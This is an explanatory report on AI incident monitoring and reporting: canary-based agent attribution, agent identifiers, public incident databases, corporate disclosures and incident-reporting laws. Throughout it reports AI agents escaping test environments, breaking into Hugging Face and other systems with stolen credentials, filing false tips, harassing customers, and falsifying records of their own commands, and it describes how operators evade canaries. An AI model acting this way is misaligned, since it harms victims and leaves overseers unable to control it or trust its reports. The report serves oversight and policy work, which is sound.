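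Searching also depends on what counts as an incident. Hoefer reports that three US agencies published voluntary guidance on control incidents in October. It defines them as incidents in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It also covers near misses. By that definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident by July 5, three days before its agents reached the internet and six days before they broke into Hugging Face. The guidance asks companies to find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system, whereas OpenAI restarted its tests after two days.

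### Tracing an agent to an unknown customer

OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually search for their own agents because they had set the tasks. If a customer runs the agent, the victim sees what the agent does but not which company's model it uses. The developer has the model's inputs and outputs and the customer's account, but can't see what the agent did elsewhere or whom it affected.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent attribution" for the missing step of identifying the operator responsible for an agent from its behaviour. The operator may mean no harm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to keep customers from cancelling discovers that guilt-inducing messages work and starts harassing people. Other operators are criminals, such as the lone attacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican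 government bodies.

Investigators can already trace individual cases through platform records, payments and court orders. Chocron and colleagues think this will become too slow as agents multiply. Their method relies on canaries, distinctive signals that someone plants where the agent will read them. It works as follows:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, that has an agreement with the companies that host models.
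2. The authority draws up a set of possible canaries and secretly picks some of them.
3. It puts the chosen canaries into something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message or a web page it is visiting, and notes the time.
4. The agent passes what it has read to its model, so the canaries end up in the hosting company's log.
5. The authority sends the company the canaries and a narrow time window.
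6. The company searches that part of its log for model calls containing enough of the canaries, and identifies the account that made them.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be a simple string, such as the made-up return number RMA-7T4Q19. Six random letters and digits have about 2.2 billion possible combinations, so an accidental match within a few minutes of traffic is very unlikely.

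A criminal can use a filter to rewrite incoming text and remove odd strings before the model sees it. For such cases Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are made up of features of the incoming content that the agent needs to do its work. On a phone call this might be a particular combination of topic and tone, and on a web page a combination of subject, layout and style. An operator who filters out these features will make the agent worse at its job.

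Semantic canaries are less distinctive than strings, so the search has to combine several. Suppose the authority plants five, and each has a 90% chance of surviving the filter. If the company requires all five to match, it finds the agent 59% of the time. If it requires at least four, it finds the agent 92% of the time, but innocent customers may match too. If the window contains 10 million other model calls and each canary appears by chance in 1% of them, about 0.5 innocent calls would match at least four. If each canary appears in 5% of calls, about 300 would. These figures assume that the canaries occur independently, but features of real conversations often occur together, so the number of false matches could be higher.

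Chocron and colleagues tested the method on agents that send messages, browse the web and attack computers. They report near-perfect detection with strings when the operator wasn't trying to evade it, and found that semantic canaries still worked against operators who adapted to them. They also found the search practical at the scale of a large hosting company.

Better detection can't remove some of the method's limits. It covers only models that run on a company's servers, including open-weight ones, because otherwise no company has a log to search. The authority must also reach the agent while it is still active, and the model that sent the false tip had finished long before Anthropic found the tip. A website could prepare for this by putting a different code on every page it serves, but that would help only if somebody became suspicious before the hosting company deleted its log.

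The authority may also have to ask several companies, because victims often don't know which model is involved, as was the case with Hugging Face. The method depends on the hosting company searching honestly, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI would have had to look for evidence against itself.

### Agent identifiers

Canaries help to find an agent's owner after trouble has started. The alternative is to label agents in advance with an agent identifier, a code attached to their requests that identifies the sender as an agent and gives the receiving website or server a company to contact. The name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records accidentally served part of this purpose, but it became useful only once the two companies were talking.

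Identifiers would probably have been most useful for the State Department forms. The website could have turned away a labelled agent, or staff could have contacted Anthropic after the first application in May, before the model filed the other 19. Labels would have helped less at Hugging Face, because the agents used other people's credentials and passed requests through outside services, which could have removed a label. Criminals would leave the label off. Websites could treat unlabelled automated visitors with more suspicion, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser can be hard to tell from a person.

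The main objection is privacy. If an agent used the same identifier on every website, website operators could combine their records and learn that the same person's agent had visited a cancer clinic, a divorce lawyer and a trade union. Someone who asks an agent to send the police a genuine tip about a murder may also have good reasons for staying anonymous.

The usual answer is for the hosting company to issue a meaningless code, different for each website, and keep the list that connects the codes to accounts. A website would then know which company to contact but not who the customer is. The hosting company would release the name only in response to a valid legal demand. It would learn little new about its customers, because it already records every model call against an account.

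That answer works better against curious websites than against governments, which could demand the list. Canaries expose fewer people, and Chocron and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs neither universal registration nor constant disclosure of who is behind an agent. They want hosting companies to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, and record each one for audit. But a request that matches 300 innocent calls would still draw attention to customers who had done nothing wrong. The operator under investigation also wouldn't know about the search, because the company has to keep it secret.

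## Public databases of AI incidents

Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI had published an account of an attack by its own agents. Public databases of AI incidents could make such warnings routine, so that one company's failure prompts others to look for the same fault. The three best-known databases take most of their cases from the news, so they contain few technical details and miss harms that journalists did not report.

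### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor's AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Someone submits an article, court filing or social media post, and an editor decides whether it describes a harm or near miss involving AI and whether the database already has it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Just 123 named people sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of these people submit articles they happen to come across.

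The interests of a few people can shape which incidents a database includes. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) noticed that the database they studied had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They suspect this is partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. Nearly all the database's sources are in English.

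The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on people to choose cases from public sources. The repository covers controversies as well as incidents, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. In 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. But it groups only articles that appear within about four days of each other, so news of a lawsuit filed months after a death can create another entry for the same death.

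Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

A harm that someone has noticed and linked to AI enters these databases only if somebody also publishes a record of it and the database picks it up. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems that covertly work against people's wishes, says that technical failures rarely make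 the news unless somebody dies.

### Missing causes and versions

A newspaper can report that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous advice on a certain day, but usually not which version or system prompt produced it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an AI system used. Two car crashes set off by different events can therefore look alike in the databases, with similar injuries and the same broad technical cause.

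Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, describe the same problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. They write that reports of repeated crashes by one model of car often lack the details needed to tell the causes apart. Other harms have no clear boundaries. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against many families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. The editors can't say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and they had to choose between recording one incident and recording one for each family.

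Mandatory reporting of AI incidents would help but would probably still leave gaps, because companies may not have kept the relevant logs. It may also be impossible to know what would have happened without the AI system, as in cases of suicide.

Good records help researchers find the causes of harm. Richards and colleagues cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, in the first crash where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study was possible because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. *The Agent Incident Registry* tries to improve records of AI agent failures. It requires every entry to state how the failure happened and marks a field as missing when the sources don't support an answer, though it can't supply the missing information.

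### What a rising count means

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They combined estimates of the number of chatbot users with OpenAI's figures for how often users discuss suicide and how often its models answer badly.

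| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot answered badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share answered badly | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

By these estimates, the total number of bad answers rose while the number per conversation fell. The absolute figures are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad answers on deliberately difficult conversations. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. With even fairly modest allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%.

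Almost all the useful information came from a developer's own logs. The incident database showed little more than that such cases exist. Better denominators for incident rates are available for some other systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses driverless-car mileage reported to California as the denominator and Google search data to adjust for publicity.

### What companies told their investors

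If a company's management learns of harms, its public statements might show signs of this. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Companies that file with the SEC must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

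The team combined the three databases as they stood in early September 2026. It dropped OECD entries that described no actual harm or no real role for AI, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. For incidents with both dates recorded, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days.

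Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then read every record and the articles cited in it. It gave each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and identified who was harmed and which organisations had provided or deployed the system. It had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model independently repeated a tenth of the work. A human coder who checked 100 incidents agreed with Opus almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance).

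The team also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted their statements about AI into the same 24 types. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from before and after the incident. For each of these 1,901, the team checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether it then named it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

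| When the company named the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies did not disclose the risk type for 33% of system failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks on the AI itself), compared with 98%, or 165 of 169 incidents, for harms to social systems, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. One example of a harm to social systems is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. Harms spread across many people rarely give any one of them grounds to sue.

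Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to social systems it was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves (1.7%). Another 23, or about 1%, led a company to revise its next filing to name the technology, product or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in its July 2022 filing. More often, companies seem to have added warnings because of general concern about AI. Companies began to mention a type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these came within a year of the company's own incident of that type. Almost all of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

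### How much the filings can tell us

The study excludes many of the most important developers because they were private. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the SEC's records except Alphabet, and other private companies, including Anthropic, were also linked to many. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the rest.

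The matching counts vague sentences as disclosure, so a stricter test would find less disclosure. In a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type was disclosed both before and after the incident, almost half of the matches rested on general warnings like Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed." Even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no such warning.

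The study measures public acknowledgement, which is only loosely related to whether the news reached anyone who could change the product. A company can fix a fault without mentioning it to investors, or mention a risk every year and fix nothing, so a missing warning doesn't show that the engineers were unaware. It also doesn't mean that the company broke the law, since one incident may be trivial to Alphabet's investors.

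### Tracing incidents to a model's supplier

When a product built on another company's model fails, the model's supplier may be the only firm able to fix the fault. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded the supplier of the failed component where sources named one, but they do not publish how often sources did. In an appendix, they report that counting these suppliers as responsible would add only 53 incidents to the 1,901, including 11 through Alphabet and 10 through Meta. This count excludes private suppliers such as OpenAI, so the number of traceable cases is probably much larger.

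In 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse (45%), the sources named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI. In Richards and colleagues' sample from the AI Incident Database, however, both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, and neither was known in 9.4%. Four-fifths of the cases where neither was known were deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).

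### Who responds after a harm

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged public responses from developers and deployers, hoping that these would supply the missing technical details. Richards and colleagues downloaded the full database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted every incident by who was harmed and whether the responsible companies were known, then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with tagged responses. They also compared incidents that drew a response with similar ones that did not.

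Of the 163 reports that editors tagged as responses, only five were official statements from the organisation responsible. (One passage of the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its other figures.) No company appeared to have submitted any of them to the database. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and the operator of a security robot issued a report after the robot hit a 16-month-old boy. In their statements, the organisations promised improvement but did not say what they would change.

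The other tagged reports were mostly quotations that journalists had obtained or reactions from victims and politicians. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adjust it.

Responses were no more likely when the companies responsible were known. The developer and deployer were the same company in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Neither was known in 9% of all incidents but in 29% of those with responses. The 33% and 29% represent only about 16 and 14 incidents, and when neither company was known, the responses came from the public. For instance, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents organised and state politicians promised a new law. Richards and colleagues also found no response from a large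 technology company when another business had deployed its language model.

The database can't show how often companies quietly fix faults. The sample also predates the detailed accounts of chatbot faults that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in 2025, which included the kind of information the editors had wanted.

### What developers can use

Developers can use the databases to decide what to test. The AI Incident Database lets people search some incidents by the system's purpose, its technical method and the likely cause of failure. Annotators mark each cause as known or potential, which helps readers tell established faults from guesses. Someone designing a recruitment tool could read about earlier failures and check for the same ones. The search doesn't show how common a failure is, and the annotations covered only 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues described them.

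Neither Richards and colleagues nor Allmendinger and colleagues document a case of a database entry leading a company to change a product. Allmendinger and colleagues describe changes after incidents, but attribute them to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. For example, Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.

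Publishing specific measurements seems to work better. The same paper cites an audit that compared the error rates of commercial AI products, and the companies then narrowed the gaps between groups of people. An audit names a product and gives engineers a result they can reproduce, while a news story may do neither. Many companies could provide that detail about their own incidents, but fear of lawsuits discourages them from writing it down.

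### Pooling reports about one system

Another approach is to ask the people a system affects. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing channel for reports about one particular system, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan program. It would work as follows:

1. An administrator chooses the system and decides who can report. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.
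2. People who think the system has treated them badly fill in a standard form. Depending on the system, it might ask for the date, the conversation or the person's age group.
3. The administrator pools the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
4. When a pattern passes an agreed threshold, the administrator acts, for example by restoring an older model or starting an investigation.

If a hospital uses a program to write up doctors' consultations, one wrong note could be chance. But repeated errors about pregnancy complications would give the hospital a reason to warn its maternity staff and report a specific problem to the developer.

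Dai and colleagues think social media served as an informal incident database in April 2025, when many people complained on X about the flattering version of ChatGPT and likes and reposts showed how widely others agreed. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. These remained separate personal stories, and OpenAI did not act on them as quickly. Dai and colleagues admit delusions were also harder to fix than a single bad update.

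Pooling reports could reveal harms that no individual can see, such as a hiring program that marks down older applicants. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this kind of discrimination. In an invented example, people over 50 make up 20% of applicants but file a third of the reports, so they report at twice the rate of younger applicants. If they are at most 1.5 times as likely as younger applicants to report a bad experience when they have one, they must be having bad experiences at least 1.33 times as often. If they might be three times as likely to report one, the higher reporting rate isn't evidence that they have more bad experiences.

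The test also has to allow for repeated checking. An analyst who tested each week's new reports at the usual 5% threshold would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. The proposed method keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how long it runs.

### Lessons from vaccines and drugs

The closest precedent is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States, where anyone can report an illness that followed a vaccination. Officials look for illnesses that appear more often than expected, then investigate whether the vaccine caused them. After the first Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have identified this group sooner if they had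 broken down the reports by age and sex from the start.

Health officials know roughly how many doses people have received, but an outsider who collects reports about a chatbot usually doesn't know how many people used it or how many had the same problem and didn't report it. NASA warns that its reports from pilots similarly can't show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common.

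Drug-safety analysts partly make up for not knowing the number of users by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose 60 of 500 complaints about a chatbot's new version concern delusions (12%), against 40 of 2,000 complaints about older versions (2%). The ratio is 6, which is a good reason to investigate. But if an unrelated billing fault brings in another 1,500 complaints about the new version, the share falls to 3% and the ratio to 1.5, although the chatbot is just as dangerous as before.

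Collecting complaints isn't enough if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned and requires an answer. Academics have found worrying patterns in its complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the complaints as a whole. Ride-hailing drivers had more success with FairFare, a tool that pooled their pay records to produce statistics that influenced legislation.

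### False reports and missing ones

People can file false reports to damage a company, much as organised groups flood films and games with bad reviews. Honest reports can also mislead, because publicity about a fault encourages more people to notice and report it. A developer could check many complaints about a hosted chatbot against the chatbot's logs, especially if each answer carried a version identifier. An outside administrator of a public database would have to trust the reports or ask the developer for help.

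Underreporting may be a bigger problem. People won't file a report if they don't know that a system affected them, and others will give up if the form is long. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in other fields typically require companies to report and allow the public to do so voluntarily. Some accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. Anonymity would help a worker who fears dismissal, but it makes false reports harder to detect.

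A developer that collects incident reports itself knows how many people use its system and when it changed, and it can correct faults, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside organization can publish the results but has little information about the product and no control over it. In 2021 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's recommendations often led people to videos they regretted watching, especially in countries where English wasn't the main language. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Outside projects also struggle to find lasting funding. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check whether Uber Eats had underpaid them, no longer exists.

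## Reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York

Mozilla could publish evidence about YouTube's recommendations but had no power to make YouTube explain what it had changed. Governments have more power, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report some kinds of incident. The thresholds for reporting are high, and nearly all the duties require developers to report to an authority. Only one provision, which does not apply yet, requires businesses that use an AI system to inform the company that provides it.

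### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the term "serious incident" a legal meaning. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
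- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market ("providers") to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include software for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 days and any other serious incident within 15 days. They don't have to report near misses.

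The reporting period starts once the provider knows of the incident and has either established a link to its system or thinks one reasonably likely, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate and correct the fault. Under the same article, it must not alter the system in a way that could hamper later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. A company therefore couldn't silently replace a faulty version before anyone had examined it.

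The hardest question is often whether AI caused the harm, as it was in the suicide cases. In draft guidelines on Article 73, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, counts an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it, even if the link is indirect. Under this test, a provider could not decline to report an incident merely because other causes had contributed to the harm.

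A hiring program that marks down older applicants could breach fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the draft makes such breaches reportable only when they are large-scale, and gives biased recruitment software as an example. But a vendor that has never compared selection rates by age doesn't know of any breach, so the deadline for reporting it never starts to run.

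The draft guidelines also have a gap for harms that build up from many small events. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* gives the example of a cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, that state-linked attackers divided into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude. The attack would not clearly be reportable because no single event did the damage.

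Providers don't have to follow Article 73 yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU then postponed its rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*), moving the main start to December 2027. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

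Developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must already report serious incidents. The EU AI Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

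"Without undue delay" is vague, so a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the deadlines are five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

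California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
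2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must report within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

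Late in the bill's passage, legislators limited some categories on the list to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. This maximum applies to each violation, the law firm O’Melveny explains, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined safety incidents by reference to a much larger harm, the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's definition instead. It takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time, with the same deadline and essentially the same definition.

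| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed, mainly to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The provider and the authorities | Immediately for serious incidents | Postponed, mainly to December 2027 |
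| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the largest general-purpose models | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

### Who tells the developer

Apart from Article 26, every duty in the table starts only once a company knows about the incident, so deadlines don't help while a company is unaware of one, as Anthropic was of the false murder tip. They can, however, shorten the time between a company's discovery and its report. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI learned that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI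 later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. Article 73 allows incomplete first reports to avoid such delays.

Article 26 could help with that earlier stage. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* explains that deployers must notify the provider when they have reason to think a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also stop using the system and tell the authorities. If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, before anyone else. A hospital that noticed a program missing a type of tumour would have to report the problem to the provider and the authorities as well as stop using the program.

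The duty is much less useful for harms that no single deployer can detect. Suppose ten employers use the same biased hiring program, and each has 200 older and 200 younger applicants. At the selection rates in the earlier example, each employer would see a gap of about one standard error, which could easily be chance, so none would have reason to report it. The combined results would show a gap of about three standard errors, but Article 26 doesn't require the employers to send ordinary results to the vendor. An employer that suspects bias may also hesitate to report it, because its notice would be evidence that it had discriminated.

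The notice may also not reach the model's developer. The provider of a hiring program is the firm that sells it, which may have built it on another firm's model, and Article 26 doesn't require the provider to pass the notice on. The article also doesn't cover most chatbots, which are not high-risk systems, or people who use AI privately, whom the Act does not count as deployers.

Other laws have channels for the public. California's *SB 53* requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for anybody to report a critical safety incident, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send. The law's definition of such an incident also excludes nearly everything an ordinary person would want to report. For example, a chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide would probably fit none of the four kinds of incident it covers.

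China's rules on generative AI go further in one respect, as they have required companies since August 2023 to give users a channel for reporting problems (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The same rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, so the channel also serves censorship.

HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that, under British and EU data-protection law, a breach of personal data is reportable even if no human carried out the attack. The duty to report falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, which tells its regulator and sometimes the people affected. The developer of the intruding model may be the last to find out, particularly if the victim can't identify it.

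### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

On July 20, OpenAI connected the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with its own test, and it told the public the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, and California's 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI disclosed the link sooner than any of these laws would have required. The dispute is over whether it had to tell an authority at all.

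At a hearing in August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached a similar but less definite conclusion in July. Nobody had died or been hurt, which left only the category of deception, and that category has three conditions:

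- **The model deceived its developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to use stolen information. But they may simply have tried every available means of finishing the task, and it was not yet clear whether they had hidden anything. METR later found that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands, which strengthens the case for deception, although the changes were small.
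- **It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets this condition.
- **The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the financial damage was limited and a hack of this kind is a long way from mass casualties.

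A developer has to report only if all three conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge whether they are met without the details a report is supposed to provide. They add that even a compulsory report would need to include little more than the date and a short summary.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a sensible general rule, but the Hugging Face attack began with models leaving the environment meant to contain them. Before the late amendments, the law's loss-of-control category might have covered the attack even without an injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have applied, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards"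 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The threshold makes this hard to check, because an absence of reports could mean that no company has had a qualifying incident or that some have failed to report one.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require it for future ones. Other writers doubt that this incident was reportable, for two reasons.

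The attack may not meet the definition of harm. Fischer and Presta observe that it killed or injured no one, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

The other concerns models that a company has not released. The Next Web explains that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* makes the same point and adds that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the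 attack, was not an internal research model, so OpenAI's duty may have depended on how much each model contributed. The argument for an exemption would be stronger if a company used only unreleased models.

OpenAI's reporting has varied since. It filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm. It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

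A report also gives the authority a reason to ask for more information. The AI Office decided that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough about the summer's incidents and sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act gives the office power over these cases.

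### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for a think tank on AI governance, starts from an awkward fact. Several governments already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of the year's incidents from the AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. The brief recommends that governments:

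1. require reports of near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source
5. specify what data developers must keep
6. try out safe harbours, which shield companies that report early and candidly from some consequences
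7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and see that the whole industry hears the lessons

Rules requiring reports on near misses and internal tests could have made a difference at OpenAI. Its staff saw agents break their restrictions around May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a 15-day limit, a report would have been due by about June 10. A report on the server break-in of July 5 would have been due on July 8 under a 72-hour limit, three days before the attack began. Under a 15-day limit, it would have been due on July 20, which was too late. Officials might not have understood either report, but whoever wrote them at OpenAI might have connected warnings that the leaders of incident response had missed.

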